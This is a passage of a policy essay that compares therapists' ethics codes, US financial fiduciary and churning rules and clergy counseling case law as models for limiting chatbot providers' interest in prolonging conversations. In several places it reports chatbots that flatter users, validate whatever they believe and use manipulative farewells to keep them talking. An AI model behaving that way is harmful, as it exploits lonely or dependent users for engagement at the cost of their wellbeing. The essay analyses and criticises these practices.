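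Attachment makes both problems worse, but therapists can't simply avoid it. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) describes a strong, trusting relationship between patient and therapist as one of the most reliable predictors of successful treatment. That relationship can also make a client reluctant to ask whether she still needs therapy.

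Like therapy clients, chatbot users confide and can mistake flattery for an impartial opinion, but their attachment varies much more. A user who talks to an assistant every night about her marriage may form a strong bond with it, which won't happen to someone who just asks for a tax deadline. The reasons for the therapists' rules therefore apply to only some conversations with a general-purpose assistant, and the same person may have both kinds.

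### Therapists also gain when treatment continues

A therapist who charges by the session loses income when a client recovers. Health economists call the general problem supplier-induced demand, where the person selling a service also advises the buyer on how much to buy. If therapists are allowed to work under this incentive, it seems unfair to disqualify a chatbot company for a similar one. A flat subscription may even give the company less reason to prolong a conversation than a per-session fee gives a therapist to book another appointment.

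This is right about incentives, but therapists also work under limits that make the incentive harder to act on, starting with the purpose of the treatment. Psychologists must tell clients early how they expect therapy to proceed. Counselors and their clients draw up a plan that offers a reasonable promise of success, and regularly review whether it is still working. If a client came for help sleeping through the night and now does, another month of appointments needs a new justification.

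A general-purpose assistant has no such plan unless the user asks for one. Even then, the provider has no professional duty to compare the eighth week with the first.

Colleagues are a second check on therapists. Counselors must monitor their own effectiveness and take reasonable steps to have peers help them evaluate it. A colleague who hears that a case has gone on for three years without change can ask why, and doesn't profit if the therapy continues. The check is fairly weak, because the counselor usually chooses the colleague and describes the case. A chatbot provider's safety staff may examine conversations more systematically, but they work for the company that receives the revenue. Outside auditors would be a closer equivalent to a therapist's colleagues.

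Counselors also may not give or take commissions for referring clients to other professionals, and those who work for an agency generally may not steer its clients into their own private practices. A counselor loses a client when she refers one elsewhere, but at least no commission influences where she sends the client. This limit would be fairly easy to apply to AI assistants, since they can suggest a therapist or a support group in seconds.

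Some of the strongest limits on exploiting a client's dependence come from outside the codes. A therapist has a limited number of hours to sell, and one with a waiting list can fill a recovered client's place the following week. Insurers may refuse to pay for more sessions. A client who comes for one hour a week spends the other 167 without her therapist, which gives her time to rely on other people. A chatbot is available at all hours, and its provider does not need one user to leave before it can serve another.

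Chatbots also differ from therapy in scale. A therapist who drags out treatment affects only her own clients, and she mostly has to guess what keeps them coming back. A company that tests its chatbot on large groups of users, as Chai and Meta did, can measure which version brings people back most and give it to everyone.

Still, the limits on therapists leave gaps. A client who pays privately may see the same therapist for years without an insurer or a colleague ever asking about it. Long treatment isn't proof of exploitation, because people with chronic illnesses may benefit from it. Since therapists legitimately profit from continued treatment, the pay-per-session objection rules out a ban on profiting from continued use. A company that profits this way could still be required to check whether continued use is helping.

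### Enforcement and its blind spot

The APA can expel members who break its code and notify other bodies. It can also act against a member after a felony conviction or the loss of a license. For penalties short of expulsion, it generally decides on the written record, with no guarantee of a hearing. The American Counseling Association's (ACA) ethics committee handles complaints against active members, according to the association's *Ethical & Professional Standards*.

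State licensing boards can make an association's code part of their own rules. The American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), the draft replacement, explains that these boards may punish violations whether or not the psychologist is a member, and that the association does not control how they interpret the text. Violating the code in such a state can therefore lead a board to suspend or revoke a psychologist's license. Boards also commonly issue reprimands and order further training or supervised practice.

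Regulators can also write their own codes. *The new Code of conduct for psychologists* (2026), from HPCA, the authority that supports health regulators in New South Wales, explains that the state's psychology council has judged conduct by a code from the Psychology Board of Australia since December 1, 2025. Before that, the standards came from a professional society's code. The board had concluded that its own code would make regulation more effective and consistent. A regulator-written code is the better model for chatbots, because the American codes are written for individual practitioners and barely cover training targets.

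Clients can also sue for malpractice. Both American codes state that a violation does not by itself make a therapist legally liable. A client generally has to show that the therapist fell below the standard of competent practice and injured her as a result. The client's expert witness may cite the code as evidence of that standard, and the therapist's expert may reply that the code leaves room for clinical judgment. If the only injury is a few months of unnecessary fees, the lawsuit may cost more than the client could recover.

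Disciplinary figures would be a poor guide to how often therapists prolong treatment for money. Boards depend heavily on complaints, and a client who enjoys sessions she no longer needs is unlikely to make one. Unnecessary treatment is also harder to prove than a sexual relationship with a client, which breaks a clear rule and often leaves messages as evidence. Whether a client needed another month of therapy may be only a matter of clinical opinion.

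A system that relied on complaints about chatbots would miss the same cases, because people tend to like being flattered. But providers often hold transcripts and usage records for very large numbers of conversations, so a regulator could look for patterns across users without waiting for one of them to object. This would reduce users' confidentiality, which matters a great deal when they have discussed something as private as their marriage.

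### Applying the duty to stop after eight weeks

The separated woman has talked to her assistant 56 nights in a row. A therapist seeing her weekly would have had about eight sessions and might well recommend more, because two months is early in the grief that follows a separation. The therapist would not have a duty to stop just because she was still sad.

It would become relevant if the conversations had stopped changing anything. She might ask for the same reassurance about her husband each night and sleep no better than in the second week. She might keep putting off the decision about her $60,000 because talking about it brings enough relief to let her wait. If she were skipping the divorce support group to stay home with the assistant, a therapist would have to consider whether continuing was doing harm. She might also have recovered and kept talking to the assistant out of habit. She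 would then no longer need the conversations as treatment, though she might reasonably still enjoy them.

The woman may be slow to notice this, because she feels relief every evening and can easily mistake it for recovery. Her friends might notice, but only if she told them about the conversations.

The provider could find the pattern in its records, but no person or program looks for it unless the provider has built a check. Its retention figures show only that she came back every day for eight weeks.

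A check would also make mistakes. Suppose a million people use an assistant this way and 50,000 of them are worse off for it. A check that caught 80% of those 50,000 and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would flag 40,000 people correctly and 95,000 incorrectly, so about seven in ten of the people it flagged would not be worse off.

Those numbers are invented, but they show why a provider should not respond by locking accounts. Some of the people locked out would have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Counselors have a duty to stop, but they also have a duty not to abandon clients, and they help arrange further care where it is needed. The assistant could instead ask the woman in the fourth week what she hopes will change, and return to her answer in the eighth. If little had changed, it could tell her so, suggest a therapist or the support group, and stop encouraging the nightly conversations.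 It could still help her with recipes and bank forms.

### What the APA asks of chatbot makers

In its November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, though it accepted that they might supplement professional treatment. It contrasted chatbots that tend to validate whatever users believe with therapists, who learn when to support or challenge a patient. It also argued that the "core architecture" of many language models is often built for maximum engagement, like the endless scroll of social media.

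That description is too broad. The evidence from Meta and Chai suggests that models keep people talking because of what providers reward in training and how they select among models and replies. A model's architecture does not require this behavior, which matters for regulation because providers can change how they train and select without giving up the technology.

The advisory recommends that developers make it clear throughout that the user is talking to an AI, and state prominently that it cannot replace a qualified professional. To reduce emotional dependence, developers should add prompts to take breaks, limit the chatbot's memory and cut back on features that make it seem human. The chatbot should not draw users away from conversations with real people. It should be built to detect and interrupt harmful conversations, such as those about self-harm or disordered eating, and psychologists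 should be involved throughout its development. The advisory's recommendations to lawmakers include a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

Limiting memory would make it harder to carry out a duty to stop. The APA aims to prevent the illusion of a continuous relationship, but therapists keep records partly to tell whether a client is making progress. An assistant that kept no memory of the woman from day to day could not detect that her eighth week resembled her second. Limiting memory might not prevent dependence either, since the flattering chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial had its effects without any memory between conversations. It might be better to let the assistant remember what it needs to review her progress, and to bar the provider from using those memories to bring her back.

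The APA cannot compel a chatbot company to do any of this, but its code already binds members who work for one as psychologists. Under standard 1.03, if an employer's demands conflict with the code, members must explain the conflict, make their commitment to the code known and take reasonable steps to resolve it. A psychologist at a companion-app company would therefore have to object to a retention target that exploited lonely users, while an engineer working on the same target would have no such professional duty. The 2024 draft of the code would also name artificial intelligence and the development of digital therapeutics among the areas it covers.

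## Financial advisers: the rule against advice that pays the adviser

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 is a closer model for chatbot providers than a psychologists' code because it covers firms. The Act treats investment advisers as fiduciaries, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces that duty. Brokers, who buy and sell securities for customers and often earn a commission on each trade, have a separate and somewhat weaker duty. The separated woman with $60,000 to invest might deal with an adviser or a broker, and many firms are both.

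### The Advisers Act duty

The leading case on the Act, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), involved a newsletter with about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times in 1960, its publisher bought shares, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later, a practice known as scalping. It did not tell subscribers about these trades.

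The SEC wanted a court order requiring the publisher to disclose such trades. Two lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the publisher meant to injure its subscribers or that any of them had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the SEC needed to prove neither. Congress had intended to "eliminate, or at least to expose" conflicts that might bias an adviser, consciously or unconsciously. It therefore made no difference whether the publisher honestly believed in its recommendations.

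This reasoning suits chatbots well, because a rule that required proof of intent would miss any bias that training produced by accident.

The Court also drew on an SEC study concerned with benefits to the adviser other than the advice fee. By that reasoning, a chatbot subscription resembles the newsletter's $18 fee and is not a conflict in itself. Advertising revenue that depends on what the chatbot recommends is much more like the publisher's trading profits.

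The remedy was mild, since the publisher could have continued trading if it had told subscribers about it. The Court stressed that a suit for damages might require more proof than a request for a disclosure order. In 1979, it held that clients cannot sue for damages under the Act's antifraud section, so the SEC is the main enforcer of the federal duty.

Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), an adviser must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. The disclosure must be specific, so an adviser that already receives payments for recommending a fund cannot write that it "may" receive them. By the same standard, a chatbot company that already trains on return visits could not tell users that it "may" use engagement data.

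Clients can give informed consent to a conflict simply by staying with the adviser, who does not have to check that each one understood it. But an adviser may not rely on consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand the conflict. The SEC accepts that some conflicts are too complex to explain to ordinary clients. The adviser must then remove the conflict or reduce it until it can be explained. A retention metric that feeds into a reward model could well be such a conflict. Researchers have also tested in experiments whether disclosure protects people even when they understand it.

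An adviser whose client has consented to a disclosed commission must still give advice in the client's best interest. This is stricter than a rule that requires only disclosure, but more permissive than the psychologists' standard 3.06, which has no exception for clients who accept a conflict.

A client cannot waive an adviser's fiduciary duty entirely. The SEC rejects contracts in which the adviser disclaims being a fiduciary or the client waives all conflicts at once, even if the client is sophisticated. The parties may still agree on a narrower service, such as a single financial plan for a one-time fee. Under a similar rule, a chatbot provider could limit its assistant to explaining how index funds work, but it could not let the assistant recommend a fund and then disclaim the duty of loyalty in its terms of service.

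The scope of the service also determines how closely the adviser must monitor the client's affairs. An adviser who wrote a one-time plan usually has no duty to check on it later, while one who charges a continuing fee has a fairly extensive duty. The SEC gives a change in marital status as an example of an event that could require the adviser to ask new questions. The woman's separation would have come up in eight weeks of nightly conversations with an assistant, but not in one anonymous question to a chatbot about bonds.

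### The rule for brokers

Brokers' main federal duty is Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019. A broker who recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without putting the broker's own interest first. The rule (*Regulation best interest*, eCFR) treats conflicts differently depending on who has them and how they arise.

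A brokerage firm must at least disclose all conflicts connected with its recommendations. If a conflict gives an individual employee a reason to put the firm's interest or their own ahead of the customer's, the firm must also mitigate it. For example, it might pay the same commission on competing funds so that the employee earns no more by recommending the expensive one. The firm must also prevent a limited product menu from leading to recommendations that put its interest first.

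Firms must eliminate sales contests, quotas, bonuses and non-cash rewards that depend on selling particular securities within a limited period. For instance, a firm could not offer a trip to Hawaii to whoever sells the most of one fund in March. Regulators can enforce this ban without showing that an incentive changed any particular recommendation.

The contest ban would be fairly easy to adapt. A legislature could ban chatbot companies from paying product teams bonuses for raising the number of late-night sessions in a quarter. The mitigation rule would work badly if copied word for word, because it targets the incentives of individual salespeople. Under the brokers' rule, a company-level conflict may need only disclosure, so a chatbot version would have to require providers to mitigate their own incentives too.

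### Churning and long conversations

A broker who earns commissions has a reason to recommend many trades, much as a chatbot provider may have a reason to prolong conversations. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, describes a customer named Laura whose account lost more than $9,000 in under a year while her broker made more than $11,000 in commissions. FINRA calls this excessive trading, commonly known as churning.

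Churning is the closest financial analogue to prolonging conversations because the harm comes from the total number of trades or replies. Each trade may look sensible, just as each chatbot reply may be kind and accurate. Regulation Best Interest therefore requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a series of recommended trades is not excessive, even if each trade would be in the customer's interest on its own.

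Suppose a broker manages the woman's settlement for a year and her account averages $60,000. He recommends purchases worth $420,000, and she pays $13,200 in commissions and other costs. Regulators would calculate two ratios:

- Turnover = $420,000 ÷ $60,000 = 7
- Cost-to-equity = $13,200 ÷ $60,000 = 22%

A turnover of seven means she has in effect bought a whole new portfolio every 52 days. The cost-to-equity ratio is the return she needs to cover her costs. If her investments earned 8% before costs, she would gain $4,800 and pay $13,200, for a net loss of $8,400 that year.

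FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 18-13* (2018) gives the usual warning levels, drawn from decades of disciplinary and court decisions. Her account exceeds both.

| Measure | Her account | Generally indicates excessive trading | Lowest level in a cited finding of excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual turnover | 7 | 6 | 2.10 |
| Cost-to-equity | 22% | Above 20% | 8.7% |

The levels are only guides, because what counts as excessive trading depends on the customer. The low figures in the last column come from cases involving conservative investors. In a 1989 case, a turnover of 9.6 was not excessive because the customers wanted to speculate and could afford the losses. A woman who may need her money for a deposit in the spring would be much more like the conservative investors.

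Two features of these rules could also work in a chatbot rule. First, regulators can prove a violation of the excessive-trading rule without evidence of the broker's state of mind, which they would need to prove churning as a form of fraud.

Second, customers no longer have to show that the broker controlled their account. Under the older rule, a broker could have control if a customer routinely followed advice she could not evaluate. FINRA objected that requiring proof of control in effect made customers admit they were unsophisticated and gave unscrupulous brokers a defense. FINRA's current *2111. Suitability* omits the requirement, as does Regulation Best Interest, which now covers most recommendations to retail customers. A chatbot law that protected only users who could prove they were dependent would have much the same flaw.

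The ratios remain in use. The law firm Orrick (2026) describes a FINRA settlement over trading from 2018 to 2023, in which turnover reached 17.33 and cost-to-equity 111%. Customers paid about $2 million in commissions and trading costs and lost about $2.7 million. According to FINRA, the firm's supervisors had reports that could flag such accounts but did not use them. A chatbot provider with detailed usage records could likewise fail to use them.

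### A churning ratio for chatbots

A similar measure for chatbots would first have to separate use that the provider prompts from use that people choose. Excessive-trading rules count only trades that the broker recommended or made without the customer's permission. The equivalent for a chatbot might be sessions that begin with a reminder, or messages that follow a teaser sent after the user says goodbye.

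Judging whether a conversation is too long would also require a baseline. Dividing an account's costs by its value shows whether $13,200 is a lot, but a conversation has no obvious equivalent of account value. Forty messages may be too few to work through a custody agreement and far too many to reset a password, so the provider would need to know at least roughly what the user came for.

The hardest part is comparing what people give up with what they gain. A brokerage account records both in dollars. A long conversation mostly takes time, while its benefit might be better sleep or a decision about a divorce, and the provider's logs may not show either benefit.

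An experiment could solve part of this problem. Suppose a provider turns off reminders for a randomly chosen half of its users. Over the next month, people who still get reminders average 600 minutes with the chatbot, and the others average 480. The reminders account for 120 minutes, or 20% of the first group's time. If both groups report the same progress with whatever they wanted help with, the extra time looks like commissions on trades that earned the client nothing. If the first group has made more progress, the reminders may be worth keeping.

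Nobody yet knows what percentage should count as a warning. Regulators could start by requiring large providers to run such tests and report the results, then set levels once they had enough to compare. Any fixed level would invite companies to stay just below it, as a broker might stop at a turnover of 5.9. FINRA guards against this by not relying on any one test. A pattern of selling investments soon after buying them and putting the proceeds into others can be enough by itself to show excessive trading. The manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps could be similar evidence for chatbots, because they are suspect however long the user stays.

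Some people enjoy long conversations, and their enjoyment is a benefit. The 1989 case shows how a rule can allow for this, since the trading was judged against what the customers wanted and could afford. But wanting to speculate is different from giving in to a broker's pressure, and a chatbot rule would likewise have to distinguish users who want a long conversation from those who are pressured into one.

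### Robo-advisers and Schwab

Rules on financial advice already bind companies that give it through software. A robo-adviser collects information about a client's finances and goals, then builds and manages a portfolio automatically. The SEC's 2019 interpretation states that registered robo-advisers have the same fiduciary duty as other registered advisers. Rebell is right that no AI is a fiduciary, but the firm that runs a robo-adviser is.

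The largest test of this duty involved Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser with no advisory fee. It kept part of each client's portfolio in cash at Schwab's own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between what it earned and the interest it paid clients. If a client with $60,000 held 10% in cash and the difference was two percentage points, Schwab would make $120 a year. Many users of free chatbots also pay no fee while the company makes money from them in another way.

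In June 2022, the SEC settled with three Schwab subsidiaries. The SEC found that from 2015 to 2018 Schwab told clients that a disciplined method determined how much cash they held. Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same level of risk. The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

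The SEC could make this case by comparing Schwab's statements to clients with the firm's internal analysis, without having to show that the software had given any one client a biased answer. Regulators could use the same approach with a chatbot company that denied optimizing for engagement while choosing its models by how well they retained users. But the SEC's case rested on misleading disclosure, so a company that described its incentives accurately would be harder to pursue this way.

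### Massachusetts and Robinhood

Robinhood, a trading app, did not present itself as an adviser. It charged no commission on stock trades, but trading firms paid it for sending them customers' orders, so it earned more when customers traded more. In 2020 Massachusetts began applying a new rule that gave brokers a fiduciary duty when they made recommendations. That December, the state's securities regulator brought a case against Robinhood under the rule.

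The complaint alleged that Robinhood encouraged frequent trading with game-like features, including on-screen confetti after trades, push notifications and lists of popular stocks. One customer with no investment experience had made more than 12,700 trades in just over six months, roughly 100 per trading day. Robinhood answered that it did not make recommendations and that its customers directed their own trading.

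Robinhood also challenged the rule itself. A state judge struck it down in March 2022, finding that the regulator had exceeded its authority. In August 2023, the state's highest court reversed him and held that Regulation Best Interest did not prevent Massachusetts from imposing a stricter duty. Robinhood settled in January 2024, agreeing to pay $7.5 million and overhaul its engagement features. The settlement also resolved claims over a 2021 data breach.

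The ruling shows that a state can impose a fiduciary duty on brokers that goes beyond the federal one. The high court ruled only on whether the regulation was valid, and the settlement ended the case, so it did not establish that confetti or a push notification breaches such a duty. The central dispute was whether an app that nudges people has recommended anything, and it is likely to recur with chatbots. A reminder sent at 11 p.m. contains no explicit recommendation, but it is plainly meant to bring the user back. Private and government plaintiffs have since made similar arguments about engagement features in lawsuits against social media and chatbot companies.

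### The SEC's abandoned rule on predictive analytics

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, that would have covered such nudges whether or not they counted as recommendations. It would have applied to technology that brokers and advisers use to predict or influence investors' behavior, and to almost any communication with an investor except clerical and legally required ones. The SEC gave the example of an algorithm that drifts toward investments more profitable for the firm, then sends its recommendations to many customers through a chatbot, push notifications and a robo-adviser.

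The proposal defined a conflict by how the technology worked. A conflict existed whenever the technology took the firm's interest into consideration. Firms would have had to follow three steps:

1. Evaluate each technology for conflicts, including by testing it before first use, before any material change, and periodically afterwards.
2. Determine whether any conflict put the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests.
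3. If it did, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect.

Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough at the third step. The law firm Dechert, in *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI*, described this as a shift away from the traditional reliance on disclosure. Firms would also have had to keep records of their tests and of each time they altered, overrode or disabled a technology. Brokers would have had to keep these records for at least six years.

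If adapted to cover engagement, the proposal would address most of the problems with proving that a chatbot's replies are biased. A provider would list every training reward and release test that took return visits into account, check whether each made replies worse for users, and remove or offset those that did. A regulator could then inspect the provider's records instead of inferring its motives from millions of conversations.

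Critics thought the proposal went too far. Uyeda (2023), an SEC commissioner, argued that recent rules already covered brokers' and advisers' conflicts thoroughly. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group, objected to broad, prescriptive burdens that could discourage innovation, according to 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration*.

The complaint about breadth is partly justified. The proposal covered any "analytical, technological, or computational function" that forecast or guided investment behavior, which could plausibly include a simple retirement calculator. Firms would have had to test and document even tools that turned out to have no conflict. A chatbot rule could avoid much of this burden by covering only systems the public talks to and only metrics that influence how those systems behave.

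The claim that existing rules were enough is weaker. Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation, and Robinhood said it had made none. Advisers' duties are broader, but they do not include the testing and record-keeping that the SEC proposed.

In March 2024, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee sought a compromise, recommending reliance on the existing framework and the elimination or mitigation of conflicts where disclosure was inadequate, according to the legal publisher CCH (2024). Two members dissented, including the SEC's investor advocate, who opposed narrowing the rule to exceptionally complex and opaque technologies. The Consumer Federation of America (2023) had wanted the original proposal to state more clearly that it covered conflicts involving affiliated companies, so that firms could not evade it. The same concern would arise with a companion app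 that licensed its model from a related company.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others from the previous administration. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that the agency does not intend to issue a final rule and would have to start with a new proposal if it returned to the subject.

### Chatbots that give financial advice

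After the withdrawal, registered firms that use AI still have the older duties. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reported in October that the head of the SEC's investment management division had told advisers not to wait for AI guidance. If the woman asks a registered adviser's chatbot where to invest her $60,000, the firm cannot avoid its fiduciary duty by blaming the software.

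It is less clear whether the Advisers Act covers her general-purpose assistant. The Act applies to those in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. A provider could argue that it sells a general service that answers some investment questions only incidentally. It might also rely on an exclusion for publishers, which the Supreme Court applied in 1985 to newsletters offering impersonal advice. That argument is weaker when the assistant tailors its reply to her settlement, her income and the deposit she may need in the spring. Advice about credit card debt or an ordinary savings account would generally fall outside the Act anyway, because it does not concern securities.

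Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, for his views on brokerage and investment advice from AI agents, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Their concerns included the accountability of AI developers and the responsibilities of brokers.

Britain has also held off on new rules. The Mills Review, which the country's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned, examined AI's influence on financial choices and reported in July 2026. It proposed no AI-specific regulation and favored existing rules, such as the Consumer Duty that financial firms owe their customers (Brinsa, 2026). In *Advice Without an Adviser*, Brinsa, a commentator on AI, criticizes the delay because about 11 million British adults are open to letting AI make financial decisions within preset limits, but a general-purpose assistant owes them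 no comparable duty.

There is some evidence that people lose money by following chatbots' advice, but little on whether conflicts of interest are to blame. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults, 19% said they had lost more than $100 this way, according to PBS News' *take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (2026). The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may benefit from doubts about chatbots, and it relied on people's own accounts of why they lost money. A chatbot can also give bad financial advice without anyone profiting from it.

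## Clergy who counsel: duties that rest on trust without a licence

Like most chatbot providers, most clergy who counsel have neither a therapist's license nor an adviser's registration, and many charge nothing. When a pastor talks to a congregant about her marriage, much of what he says is religious speech, which the US First Amendment protects from government control. American courts have still held some clergy liable for exploiting people they counseled, even where no licensing board oversaw the clergy.

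Judges have been much less willing to rule on whether a pastor gave good advice. That reluctance matters for chatbots because their providers have raised free-speech defenses in court.

The separated woman could ask her pastor whether her faith permits divorce, and he would have an interest in the answer. If she divorces against the church's teaching, she may leave the congregation, which would lose her donations and her help with the Sunday school. A chatbot company has a similar interest in keeping a subscriber.

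### What the codes forbid, and whom they bind

In November 2004, six North American associations affirmed the Council on Collaboration's *Common Code of Ethics for Chaplains, Pastoral Counselors, Pastoral Educators and Students* (2004). Together they had more than 10,000 members, who worked in places such as hospitals, counseling centers, prisons and the military. Under the code, members must not exploit the imbalance of power between themselves and their clients, and must "avoid or correct" any conflict of interest or appearance of one.

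As written, this is broader than the psychologists' standard 3.06, which does not cover mere appearances. But the code does not define a conflict or explain how to correct one, so a company trying to comply with it would have little guidance. It also binds only the associations' members, so a parish minister who belongs to none of them can ignore it.

The Canadian association in the group, CASC/ACSS, has its own, more detailed *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2016), which binds all its members. They may not exploit a client's trust, knowledge and dependence for personal advantage, even after the care has ended. Whether a later business or personal relationship is proper depends partly on how long and intense the care was and how much the client confided. By that standard, a chatbot company could not use what a former subscriber had confided about her divorce to persuade her to resubscribe.

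The American Association of Christian Counselors (AACC, 2023) finalized a single code for licensed counselors, pastors, life coaches and lay volunteers. In a working draft, AACC invites all Christian counselors to adopt the code but makes it mandatory only for those with a credential from its affiliated boards. Licensed counselors may not prolong therapy on the grounds that a client can afford high fees. Pastors should not take personal fees for counseling, but they may draw a church salary.

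A salaried pastor earns the same whether he sees a congregant twice or twenty times, unlike the provider of a chatbot that carries advertising.

The AACC draft allows some dual relationships, which the psychologists' code calls multiple relationships. A counselor who takes on a second role must be able to show that the client gave informed consent and was not harmed or exploited. A similar rule for companion apps would require the provider to justify its mix of roles, rather than require an injured user to prove that the mix was harmful. The draft bans all sexual relationships with clients and calls a client's apparent consent to them "illusory" because of the counselor's power.

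When a counselor's duties conflict, the draft puts fidelity to Christ and Scripture first and the client's best interests second. The counselor may help a client think through a divorce but may not advocate one. The woman would therefore get advice from someone with a declared loyalty to something other than her. She may well have chosen a Christian counselor because of that loyalty, whereas few people choose a chatbot because it is designed to keep them using it.

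Kentucky goes further than these associations by licensing pastoral counselors. A state statute required the licensing board to write the Kentucky Administrative Regulations' *Code of ethics*, which forbids these counselors to exploit a client's trust and dependency. They may not enter a social, business or personal relationship that could impair their judgment or risk exploiting the client. If they cannot avoid a second relationship, they must take precautions against both. They also may not pay or accept money for referrals.

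The Kentucky code also bars counselors from using the relationship to further their own interests. But it allows them to charge fees that are not excessive and that they disclose at the start, so the ban seems aimed at gains beyond the agreed payment.

Kentucky's rule on continuing treatment is stricter than the psychologists' rule. A psychologist must stop once therapy has clearly lost its purpose, but a Kentucky pastoral counselor may continue only while it is reasonably clear that the client is benefiting. If nobody could tell in the eighth week whether the woman's nightly conversations were helping her, they would have to end under Kentucky's rule but could continue under the psychologists' rule.

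An AI provider bound by the Kentucky rule would need evidence of benefit. The rule would make no sense for ordinary conversation, but it might suit a product sold as emotional support. It does not apply to a Kentucky pastor without the license, however many people he counsels.

### No duty of care in California

Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old member of a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County, killed himself in April 1979. Several of the church's pastors had counseled him. His parents sued the church and four pastors for "clergyman malpractice", arguing among other things that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

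In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California ruled against Nally's parents. Until then, California courts had imposed a duty to prevent suicide only on hospitals and psychiatrists caring for a patient, and the justices declined to extend it to counselors who were not therapists. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings. Five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks, many of them at the pastors' urging, and his parents had rejected advice to hospitalize him.

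The court also worried that a broad duty to refer might stifle free and religious counseling, and that other people in despair might confide less if they feared a counselor would have them committed. The legislature had exempted clergy from the licensing rules for counselors. The court thought a common duty of care would be impractical and "quite possibly unconstitutional" because denominations differ so much in their theology, but it decided the case without settling the constitutional question.

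A footnote left open whether unlicensed counselors who "hold themselves out as professionals" could be liable. Two justices thought the church had done roughly this. It employed about 50 counselors, half the people who sought counseling there in 1979 came from outside the congregation, and a guide by one of its pastors listed suicide and schizophrenia among the problems a pastoral counselor could handle. They would have recognized a minimal duty to advise a suicidal person to seek medical care, but they agreed that the parents should lose because the pastors had given that advice.

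Some of the court's reasons do not apply to chatbot companies. The court was protecting "voluntary, noncommercial" help, whereas a provider is in business even when a user pays nothing. A secular company also has no theology that would conflict with a common standard. But the concern about deterring help applies more strongly. A provider afraid of lawsuits might make its assistant end any conversation about despair. The two justices' minimal duty would largely avoid this, because the assistant could give the required advice and keep talking.

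Nally's case also shows that a voluntary code may count for little in court. The trial judge refused to hear evidence about a pastoral counseling association's standards, noting that the pastors did not belong to the association and that other pastoral counselors had not accepted it as expert. A chatbot company that declined to sign an industry code could make much the same argument.

### Liability for betraying trust

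The Supreme Court of Colorado's *Destefano v. Grabrian* (1988) was about loyalty, whereas *Nally* was about competence and the parents' case did not depend on the pastors having gained anything. Robert and Edna Destefano, a Catholic couple, went to a priest for marriage counseling. They alleged that he began a sexual relationship with Edna while counseling her, and that this contributed to the end of the marriage. The lower courts had dismissed the case before trial, so the justices assumed the allegations were true.

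The court held that the priest owed the couple a fiduciary duty "created by his undertaking" to counsel them, and that he had breached it if the allegations were true. He could not rely on the First Amendment, because the freedom of religion defense protects only conduct that is part of a religious group's beliefs and practices, and the diocese acknowledged in its brief that sexual activity by a priest violates Catholic doctrine.

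The justices rejected Edna's separate claim that the priest had counseled her negligently, because no court had yet recognized clergy malpractice and the legislature had exempted clergy from the rules for psychologists. Colorado's psychologist board could revoke a psychologist's license over a relationship likely to increase the risk of exploiting a client, but it had no such power over a priest. Chief Justice Quinn, concurring, warned that secular standards would push clergy to counsel like secular therapists, even though many couples go to clergy because they want religious advice.

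Courts can judge disloyalty more easily than incompetence. A judge does not need to know what good pastoral advice is to see that a priest betrayed a couple by sleeping with the wife. The idea also applies outside religion. The Colorado Judicial Branch cites *Destefano* alongside brokerage cases as authority for its model jury instruction on fiduciary duty.

Five years later, in *Moses v. Diocese of Colorado* (1993), the Supreme Court of Colorado extended liability to an institution. Mary Moses Tenantry, who had a long history of mental illness, went to an Episcopal priest for counseling in 1984, and he began a sexual relationship with her. Her husband eventually complained to the bishop, who took charge of the matter. The bishop signed a letter promoting the priest to lead another church the day before he was due to discuss the complaint with her husband and the priest. He told Tenantry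 not to speak about the relationship to anyone except her husband and a priest or counselor, and gave her no further help.

A jury awarded Tenantry $1,216,500 against the bishop and the diocese. The court upheld $728,100 of that, the part for their own breach of fiduciary duty and for negligent hiring and supervision. It described an organization that "in the process of protecting itself injured a vulnerable individual." According to Church Law & Tax, a publisher on church law, the breach consisted largely of failing to help her, recommend counseling or make her understand that she was not solely to blame. A chatbot company that learned its product was harming dependent users and thought only of its reputation would be open to a similar complaint, if it owed those users a fiduciary duty.

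The court threw out the other $488,400, which the jury had awarded on the theory that the diocese was liable for the priest's own breach, because the evidence did not show that he was acting within the scope of his employment. That reasoning would help a chatbot provider much less. A priest who seduces a parishioner is breaking his church's rules, whereas a companion chatbot's plea for a user to stay serves the purpose it was built for, whether or not the provider intended that particular reply.

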